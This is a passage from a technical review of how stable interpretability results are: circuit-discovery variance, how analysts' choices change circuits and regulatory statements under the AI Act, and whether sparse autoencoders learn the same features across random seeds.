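| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
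| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The three averages cover different cases because the paraphrase test left out SVA. On the five cases that all three tests share, the means are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse by comparison. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on SVA mean very little because that circuit has only one edge.

Some of the other circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce it well. On IOI, the Llama circuits had about seven edges and disagreed with the full model on roughly two thirds of inputs. On SVA, they disagreed on 75% to 80%.

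New datasets gave much steadier circuits than the bootstrap, which is also odd, because new datasets contain sampling noise too. Circuits from two new datasets should differ about as much as circuits from two bootstrap resamples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues take the result to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But the circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test but only 15% with new datasets. The two tests probably differed in something else as well, such as the size of the datasets or of the circuits, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is hard to interpret.

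Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of their eight cases, the circuit with one edge, meets this threshold. The threshold is also stricter for small circuits. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges fail, with an index of 6/8, or 0.75, but two 100-edge circuits can each have 11 edges that the other lacks and still pass.

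### Changing the counterfactual

A patching score depends on the counterfactual input, so changing the counterfactual changes the quantity it estimates. Méloux and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuit changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2.

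Some of this change is legitimate, because a component that matters when the input is perturbed slightly may not matter when noise overwhelms it. But finding a circuit at one noise level doesn't show whether it would appear at another. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a range of noise amplitudes.

### A steadier way to score edges

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when a researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the researcher rewords the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness score varies from prompt to prompt.

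A new method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), is designed to reduce resampling variance. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the counterfactual to the original in K small steps. Let aᵏ be an edge's activation at step k and gᵏ the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

EAP-IG score = (aᴷ − a⁰) × average of gᵏ

CEAP score = Σ gᵏ × (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, whereas CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during the corresponding step.

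In an example adapted from their proof, an edge's activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. The edge changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second edge moves by 1 at each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, even though the second has the larger effect.

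Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges by their real effects when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG does not always do so. The guarantee does not extend to whole models, because later layers of a real network combine the branches in more complicated ways.

The CEAP paper tested the method on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks. For each task, it drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each subset, and compared the six possible pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about equally. The paper calls the reduction in variation substantial, but reports it only as separate curves for each model, template and circuit size, with no overall figure. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. CEAP looks like an improvement that needs no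 more compute than EAP-IG, but it can't be relied on to raise any given circuit above 0.8.

Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. They define a circuit's unfaithfulness on a prompt as

U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|

where Q is how much the output measure changes between the counterfactual and the original input. On one SVA prompt U reached 20, although most prompts from the same template had low values. Such extremes usually occur when Q(model) is close to zero. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, U is 20, but the two differ by only 0.2 in probability. Wu and colleagues prefer to add up Q over all prompts before dividing, which stops a few tiny denominators from dominating the result.

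### Different templates, different circuits

The circuit found for a task can depend on how the prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for each task, written in various templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement (SVA) fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also varied with the template on indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M, though some Greater-Than templates formed a smooth continuum instead of separate clusters.

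They conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can express the task in countless ways. If so, a researcher who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour can't be sure what the model will do with an unfamiliar prompt template.

The SVA templates, however, differ in more than wording. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun that decides the verb comes near the beginning, so attention has to carry its number forward to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers the parent", the deciding noun is the last word, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. The counterfactuals also differ. The first prompt becomes "The senator likes to watch television shows and", while the second becomes "The teachers the parents". It would therefore be surprising if the same edges handled both templates.

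Wu and colleagues also applied the circuit from the first of these prompts to the second. The full model preferred the correct singular verbs by 0.12 in probability, but with the borrowed circuit it preferred plural verbs by 0.22. They describe this as pushing the model in the wrong direction, but a circuit that carried no useful information would also have left the model preferring the plural. This is because every edge outside the circuit kept its activation from "The teachers the parents", for which a plural verb is correct.

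Earlier work found that training models with mostly zero weights shrinks circuits, but the circuits still varied between prompt templates. On a coding task about closing quotation marks, circuits from different templates had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37 in a dense model and 0.31 in a sparse model with similar loss. Models with even fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks, so they may have reused the same components for everything.

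### Do the two papers disagree about rewording?

Paraphrasing had the mildest effect of Méloux and colleagues' three tests, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80. Wu and colleagues used the same index and found almost no overlap between some templates. The choice of metric therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the two studies applied it to different things.

Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts to find one circuit per dataset, while Wu and colleagues found one circuit per prompt. If a dataset mixes several templates, averaging combines their circuits, and two averaged circuits can look alike even when the individual circuits do not. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues' standard circuit had only 20 edges, while Wu and colleagues allowed 6,000. Wu and colleagues' most dramatic result also comes from SVA, a task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

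The kind of rewording probably matters most. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each of many IOI prompts without patching. They varied the wording and the order of the names. In an ABBA prompt, such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the repeated name comes second in the opening pair, while in a BABA prompt it comes first.

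GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller groups that followed the wording. A paraphrase that keeps the names in the same order might therefore barely change GPT-2 small's circuit but still change Pythia-160M's.

The same head can also do the same job with different information. Franco and colleagues looked at one of GPT-2's name-mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. For BABA prompts, the head used a cue from earlier components that marked the correct name as the second item in a pair. That cue doesn't help with ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first, so the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these cues, so those descriptions are suggestive at best. But comparing only lists of heads would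 miss the difference.

Results from larger models give some support to the milder view. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied how open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters rate text. Circuits from paraphrased instructions overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap.

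Differences in prompts therefore explain most of the apparent conflict. It is still unclear whether two different circuits are always two different mechanisms. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that EAP-IG sometimes failed to find a faithful circuit when applied to a question but succeeded when applied to a paraphrase, and that the paraphrase's circuit then worked for the original question. In such cases the two circuits differ because the scores are noisy, and the model may be doing the same thing both times. But Wu and colleagues observed that circuits sort neatly by template, which noise alone would not produce.

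### Is there a stable core?

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weighting edges by importance might show that the edges that matter most to the circuit's function stay the same while the others change, which would make low overlap much less worrying.

Some edges and features do recur. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated a circuit search in an image model, and 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same image class. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the features that best predicted a probe's output appeared in the graphs for different prompts 6 to 21 times as often as random features. But recurrence does not show that these edges or features can produce the behavior by themselves.

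In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how circuits vary with word frequency when the task stays fixed. In their main task, copying, the model must predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They used four frequency bands and one mixed condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if patching them barely changes the output.

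The circuits differed a lot, especially in the largest model, where pairs of circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385. But a circuit from one sample worked almost exactly as well on test data from another, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Whether a core exists depends on how strictly one defines it. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. A smaller experiment on SVA gave the same result for edges shared by a majority of conditions.

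This majority core, though, is about as large as the circuits that went into it, so it is really a consensus circuit. In the SVA experiment it had between 28 and 367 edges, depending on the model, while the average circuit had between 30 and 386. The strict core, which is closer to what people usually mean by a stable core, was not enough in the larger models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. If several routes through the model can perform the same function, ACDC keeps one and discards the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. To test this, they added the edges unique to one frequency band to the strict core. In the largest model, these seemingly specialised edges raised accuracy nearly as much on the other bands (by 0.733) as on their own (by 0.756).

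Their method can also detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. The circuits for copying and recall had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and edges specific to one task gave no benefit on the other.

These results support the idea that circuits are interchangeable under mild changes to the input, though not always equally in both directions. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The sentence structure never changed, so the experiment does not refute Wu and colleagues' claim about templates. Settling that claim would require testing each template's circuit on every other template, and Wu and colleagues report only one pair.

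Coarser descriptions of a circuit tend to be more stable than its list of edges. Feldhus and colleagues found that the larger models they tested reused largely the same components even when the top edges varied. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering vectors from circuits for toxic text and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B. With resampled data, the edges had Jaccard indices of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, while the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing a few edges changes it little.

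This limits what we can infer from the 0.8 guideline. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiment, all five Pythia models fell short of it, with average indices between 0.385 and 0.795 for repeated extractions, although the circuits within each band were interchangeable. A low index is a good reason to doubt that a particular edge is essential, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the whole circuit can perform the task.

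Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting several circuits and keeping the edges that most of them share, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But their extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours with only three repeats per condition, so many researchers would not have enough compute for 100 resamples unless they used a faster, noisier method such as EAP.

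## How analysts' choices change the circuit and the claim

Two analysts can study the same model on the same prompts and report different circuits, because circuit discovery involves many choices with no agreed answer, such as what replaces an ablated activation, how to score a candidate circuit and how large the circuit may be. An analyst can defend each choice separately, but the result may depend heavily on the combination.

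### Ablation settings and faithfulness scores

Researchers first noticed the effect of analysts' choices in faithfulness scores. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference under Wang and colleagues' own settings. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports scores from below 0% to above 100% for the same circuit under other reasonable settings. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and a score above 100% means that its logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the whole model's.

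Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, while ignoring the token positions specified in the circuit gave lower ones. Ablating edges at specific positions, the combination that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The way results are averaged across prompts also affects how closely a circuit appears to match the model. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5/5, or 100%, but averaging the ratios for each prompt (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%.

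Some of these settings change the question being asked. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true algorithm was known. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, which excludes the edge from the circuit, but setting it to zero destroys the information, so the edge is included. On IOI, zero ablation similarly yields a circuit that includes the components that make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation preserves that behavior and so leaves those components out. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is only optimal relative to an ablation method.

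Another common shortcut is to keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit uses at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues later measured its effect. In their copying experiment, it raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, with the largest increase in the largest model. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete because the test keeps connections that the circuit does not contain.

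### Multiverse analysis

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of reasonable options and reports the spread of results. The method comes from psychology, where researchers had found that undisclosed choices in data analysis could make almost anything look statistically significant. Pre-registration (committing to an analysis before collecting data) removes some of that freedom but still shows the result of only one analysis. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes projects in which well-intentioned experts analysed the same dataset independently and got largely different results.

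*Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) defines a "reasonable" option as one with firm theoretical and statistical support. The number of combinations grows quickly. Five decisions with four options each give 4⁵ = 1,024 analyses.

Méloux and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, alongside their bootstrap tests. For the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they varied several settings at once, including how to combine scores across prompts, what to patch in and how to prune. This produced many different circuits, and no method gave consistently similar ones.

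### Turning a circuit into a statement for the AI Act

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a much larger multiverse analysis and asked how often the analyst's choices would change a statement made to a regulator.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of high-risk systems, including some used in employment. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) explains that a provider's technical documentation must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether the provider prepared this documentation before putting the system on the market and keeps it up to date.

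Mahale quotes a provision in Annex IV that calls for "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Another calls for an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret the system's outputs. A separate article gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. None of these passages mentions circuits, and a provider might be able to comply without one. Mahale's results matter for providers who choose to offer a circuit as evidence.

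Each specification in the multiverse combines seven choices: the discovery objective (how to score edges), the ablation operator (what replaces an activation), the source of counterfactual prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the seed, which selects the prompts. Every option comes from a published implementation. Two of the seven ablation operators use no counterfactual prompts, and each of the other five works with four sources of them, giving 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 ways to ablate. With six objectives, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds, the total is 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. Mahale had planned a seventh objective, but an error in the software library that Miller and colleagues released made it crash on every run. All specifications concern GPT-2 small on IOI.

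A fixed program then turns each circuit into a structured statement. The main version, for the person overseeing the system, gives the layers that contain most of the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). There are nine possible statements, such as "late layers, sparse". Mahale did not use a language model to write the statements because its variability would have been impossible to separate from that of the circuits.

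### Flip rate and modal share

The flip rate F is the chance that two different specifications, picked at random, give different statements. If N specifications produce statements and n꜀ of them give statement c, then

F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The modal share π* is the fraction of specifications that give the most common statement:

π* = max n꜀ / N

Suppose five of ten specifications give one statement, three give a second and two give a third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69, and the modal share is 0.5.

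Mahale proposes that a provider be allowed to file a statement only if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of disagreement. The pre-registered tolerances were 5%, 10% and 20%, so even the loosest requires 80% of specifications to agree, and the example falls well short of that.

The criterion is useful because a regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct, but the result depends on which specifications the provider includes. Adding ten specifications that all gave the most common statement would raise the modal share in the example to 0.75 and lower the flip rate to 0.43. Mahale's protocol requires a citation for every option, which makes padding the list harder but still possible. Adding defensible methods that the library lacks could also raise or lower the flip rate, so the measured rate is not necessarily a lower bound, as Mahale suggests it is.

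### How often the statement changed

The flip rate was 73.2%, where the maximum with nine statements is about 89%. The modal share was 41.1%, far below the 80% that the loosest criterion requires. Mahale also tried coarser and finer statements, and a version for the person affected by a decision. All of them failed, and the closest, a version with only two possible statements, had a modal share of 72.9%.

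These figures come from the 7,561 specifications that produced a circuit. The other 52.3% produced none because no circuit met the size threshold, which depends on the evaluation metric. The share that produced no circuit was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed, and 77.9% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. It was 63.0% and 67.9% for the other two metrics. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the 7,561 specifications instead of the planned 25%.

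Fixing one choice at a time never brought the flip rate close to an acceptable level.

| Choice fixed | Options that ran | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of counterfactual prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The 59.4% for the evaluation metric is an average over pairs that share a metric. More than three quarters of those pairs use comprehensiveness, so the average is weak evidence of what an analyst using one of the other three metrics would find.

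The table also cannot show what would happen if regulators fixed two choices together. This could matter a lot for the ablation operator and the source of counterfactual prompts, because their interaction explained 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size, and size has a large effect on the statement.

### The effect of circuit size

The threshold rule selected circuits with 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. About four fifths of the pairs in the multiverse compare circuits of different sizes, which affects most of the main results.

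The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 4%, meaning that they shared 4% of their combined edges. But if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their index is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Pairs of these two sizes make up 18% of all pairs, and low overlap between them does not show that the two analyses differ on which edges matter most.

Circuit size may also explain the disagreement between the most common statement, "early layers, distributed", and the second most common, "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Mahale calls these contradictory, but Mahale's counts imply that every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the first statement, while the second came from very small circuits. Both could be true of the same model if its few strongest connections are in the late layers and a circuit covering up to a third of the model's edges lies mostly in the early layers.

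Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the pre-registered limit of 20%, but that limit is stricter than the loosest filing criterion. For example, if 84% of specifications gave one statement and the other 16% all gave another, the flip rate would be about 27%, but the majority statement would still pass at a tolerance of 20%.

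The average is also misleading in the other direction. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always led to the same statement as others of the same size. Among circuits with 10 to 2,000 edges, which are closer to those researchers usually publish, between 34% and 58% of same-size pairs led to different statements, depending on the size. (These figures include the size class in the statement, which makes little difference once size is fixed.) So the analysis does locate the behaviour inconsistently, though less often than 73.2% suggests.

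### Why the comparison with random circuits reverses

To check whether the circuits carried any information, Mahale compared them with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Over all pairs, the random circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7% against 73.2% for the discovered ones. With size fixed, the discovered circuits had the lower flip rate, at 27.5% against 42.3% for the random ones.

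This is because random sets of 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 of the model's heads and MLPs, so they all give the same statement, even if one has 1,000 edges and another 10,000. Such sets make up 45% of the random multiverse. Discovered circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges still vary. Comparing all pairs therefore raises the random circuits' agreement because they are spread evenly over the whole model.

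Comparing only circuits of the same size removes most of the discovered circuits' stability advantage over random ones. Discovered circuits were more stable than random ones at every size up to 200 edges, but less stable at 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The overall average still favours discovered circuits, largely because 10-edge circuits supply about half of the same-size pairs. The analysis therefore finds something more consistent than chance in small circuits, but at larger sizes, random circuits of this kind score as stable too easily to be an informative baseline.

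### Different circuits with the same function

A flip in the statement would matter less if the circuits did the same thing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues' low-overlap circuits did on the copying task. Mahale's flip rate would then mostly measure how often changing the settings picks a different but equally good circuit.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer example on Mahale's model and task. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that still worked when all other edges were set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each chose the right name 100% of the time. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, about the same as for Mahale's median pair. Chen and colleagues also found a working circuit with only three edges, and could still find good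 circuits after excluding any one of the three. Because they deliberately searched for dissimilar circuits, their results show that such pairs exist, but not how often ordinary analysts would find them.

Mahale's reply is a functional test, which checks whether two circuits get the same prompts right. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two accurate circuits will agree often by chance. If each is right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

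κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Kappa alone cannot support that conclusion. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, yet kappa was near zero even for circuits from the same frequency band, which were interchangeable. Kappa can be close to zero for equally useful circuits when they make few errors and those errors are scattered. For Chen and colleagues' two perfect circuits, kappa is undefined because chance agreement is already 100%.

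The low raw agreement is more informative, but it points to a different problem, which is that many of the circuits in the multiverse seem unable to do the task at all. Mahale's smallest circuits agreed on 52% of prompts and were right on about 51%. Guessing would score 50% if "right" means preferring the correct name to the wrong one, as is usual on this task. A third of the surviving specifications are this small, with only 10 edges. At the other end of the range, accuracy reached 95% and agreement 92%.

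The discovery method may be part of the reason. Mahale used edge attribution patching and related methods. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits in models above 160 million parameters recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

The functional test therefore shows that many of the circuits differ in what they do, but not that several circuits perform the task well in different ways. A better test would first discard circuits that perform the task poorly and then measure the flip rate among the rest. This filter is defensible even if it changes the multiverse after the fact, because an analyst who presents a circuit as an explanation of a behaviour could reasonably be expected to check that the circuit produces it.

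### What the statement needs to say

Even if all the good circuits were interchangeable, a claim about where the behaviour is located could still mislead. If one adequate circuit lies mostly in early layers and another in late layers, it is wrong to tell a regulator that the behaviour depends on the early layers alone. An analyst could still claim that either circuit can do the task, but not that it is the only one that can.

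Mahale's program reports location and size, the properties most likely to differ between equivalent circuits. Flip rates were between 70% and 77% with alternative size cutoffs, so the choice of size classes is not the main problem. A statement about the model's procedure, such as that it finds the repeated name and outputs the other one, might be more stable. Mahale did not test such statements, and they would be much harder for a fixed program to derive from a circuit.

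It is also debatable how unique an explanation has to be. In their exhaustive study of very small networks, Méloux and colleagues found several valid interpretations even for a single circuit. They discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or let people control it. By that standard, two analysts could report different circuits and both be right, provided each stated what their circuit was useful for, although both circuits would fail Mahale's criterion.

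Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe a case in which such disagreement was misleading. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and a third later showed that both were partly correct but not comparable because of their methods. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines that auditors can check research against, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

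Mahale's numbers come from one small model and one task, so we cannot infer from them how often statements about a deployed high-risk system would flip. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The replication would also use a small model and the same task.

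## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features when trained again

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations with otherwise identical settings can learn different dictionaries of features if their random seeds differ.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder works out how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the original activation:

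z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the model's activation, ĥ the reconstruction, z the list of feature activations, and σ a function that sets most of them to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. SAE types differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and is trained with a penalty on the total activation (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

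### Matching the features of two dictionaries

An SAE's features have no natural order. Feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another, so researchers have to pair up features before comparing two SAEs. They usually compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several features end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find. Suppose feature a₁ has a similarity of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.3 with b₂, and feature a₂ has a similarity of 0.8 with b₁ and 0.4 with b₂. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with b₁, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for an average of (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65.

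The choice of matching method rarely matters much on real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods agreed almost completely on which features had a match, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a single score for a pair of dictionaries, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is the average absolute cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching M:

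PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) × max over M of Σ |aᵢ · a′ⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ⱼ‖)

The sum runs over the matched pairs (i, j), n is the number of features in each dictionary, and aᵢ and a′ⱼ are decoder vectors. Identical dictionaries score 1, whatever the order of their features.

Unrelated dictionaries score above 0 because the matching picks out the best accidental similarities. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, therefore reports the score of two random dictionaries of the same size as a reference. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions would score about 0.14, but two with 16 features in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes the same inflation in a related score that compares a network's learned codes with known true factors. Random codes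 scored higher when there were more to choose from.

### A shared fraction of 30% and a mean similarity of 0.80

The two best-known results on seed dependence seem to contradict each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features between seeds twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two seeds shared 30% of their features in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary of 32,768 for the much smaller Pythia-160M.

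Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them were still missing from the other eight. Many of these "orphans" looked interpretable, so a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature will reappear. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on fragments of words, often in foreign-language text.

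Song and colleagues, by contrast, reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and concluded that high consistency is achievable. But 0.80 is an average similarity, while 30% is a share of features that pass a test. An average of 0.80 doesn't determine how many pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7. All of them would pass if each had a similarity of 0.80, but only 75% would pass if three quarters matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2.

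The difference between an average and a threshold can't explain the whole gap. If only 30% of decoder pairs reached a similarity of 0.7, the average would be below 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, even if those 30% matched perfectly. The same two dictionaries could produce both published numbers only if some pairs had similar decoder vectors but failed Paulo and Belrose's other conditions.

Such pairs can be common. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but fewer than 2% also met the encoder and same-partner conditions.

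The two studies also trained different SAEs. Song and colleagues' SAEs had 16,384 features, half as many as Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAE, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs overlap more. Song and colleagues also tried many settings for each type of SAE and reported the setting with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a typical user would get.

Similarity also varied widely around their average. About 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, but 8% were below 0.34. A language model rated how alike the descriptions of matched features were on a scale of 1 to 10, and pairs in the top group averaged 8.3, compared with 1.7 in the bottom group. Rare features, those active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens, matched worst, with an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features.

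### The argument that a dictionary should be unique

Song and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect consistency, based on the spark condition. A dictionary A satisfies this condition at sparsity k if no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activation:

if Af = Af′, and f and f′ each have at most k nonzero entries, then f = f′

If a dictionary has directions a, b and c, where c = a + b, then the activation a + b could mean either that a and b are both active or that only c is. Both descriptions use at most two features, so the condition fails at k = 2.

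Under an existing theorem, two dictionaries that satisfy the condition must contain the same features, apart from order and scale, if both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of activations using at most k features per activation. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes towards these requirements because it fixes the number of active features and minimises the reconstruction error.

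The theorem requires much more than real training provides. It assumes zero reconstruction error, but Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK SAEs on GPT-2 explained 89% of the variance. It also guarantees uniqueness only for a particular set of k × C(d, k)² activations, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Even with only two of 16,384 features active at a time, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ activations, far more than the 5 × 10⁸ tokens Song and colleagues trained on.

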